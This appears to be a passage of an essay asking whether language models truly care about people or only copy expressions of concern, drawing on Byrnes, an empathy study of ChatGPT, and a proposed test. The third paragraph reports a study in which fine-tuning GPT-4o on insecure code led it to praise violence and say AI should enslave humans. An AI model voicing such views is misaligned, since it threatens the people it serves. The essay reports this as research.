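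Byrnes accepts part of this case. He thinks language models owe most of their abilities to imitation and that this may make them easier to keep well-behaved. But he thinks they imitate very differently from people, and calls their kind of imitation "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A child copies her older sister because she wants something, perhaps to be like her sister or to win her approval. Training directly makes a language model more likely to produce what the human writer produced, without any such motive. Byrnes therefore doesn't expect the benefits to extend to a future AI that works out its own plans by reinforcement learning.

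The argument that models copy only the expression of concern starts from how easily concern and its expression can occur separately. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions with answers that doctors had posted online. Health professionals rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, but fewer than 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were probably brief because they were busy, so their short answers don't show that they cared less than ChatGPT about whether the patients recovered.

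Human text also contains plenty of cruelty, and a model that can write a kind nurse can also write a convincing torturer. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that a small amount of further training can change the character a model presents. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. When asked a selected set of unrelated questions, the resulting model praised violence, said that AI should enslave humans, or gave similar answers about 20% of the time. The original model's kindness was evidently not a fixed property of everything it had learned about people. Human kindness can also change with circumstances, but few people would become hostile to humanity because they had copied out insecure code.

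A better test would resemble the experiment with the rats and the levers. A model would do a task in which the highest-scoring method harms someone who never complains and whom no evaluator mentions. If the model accepted a lower score to avoid the harm, even in settings unlike its training, copied phrases of sympathy would be a poor explanation. Researchers could then weaken the model's representation of that person's welfare and check whether it switched to the harmful method while still being able to identify who would suffer.
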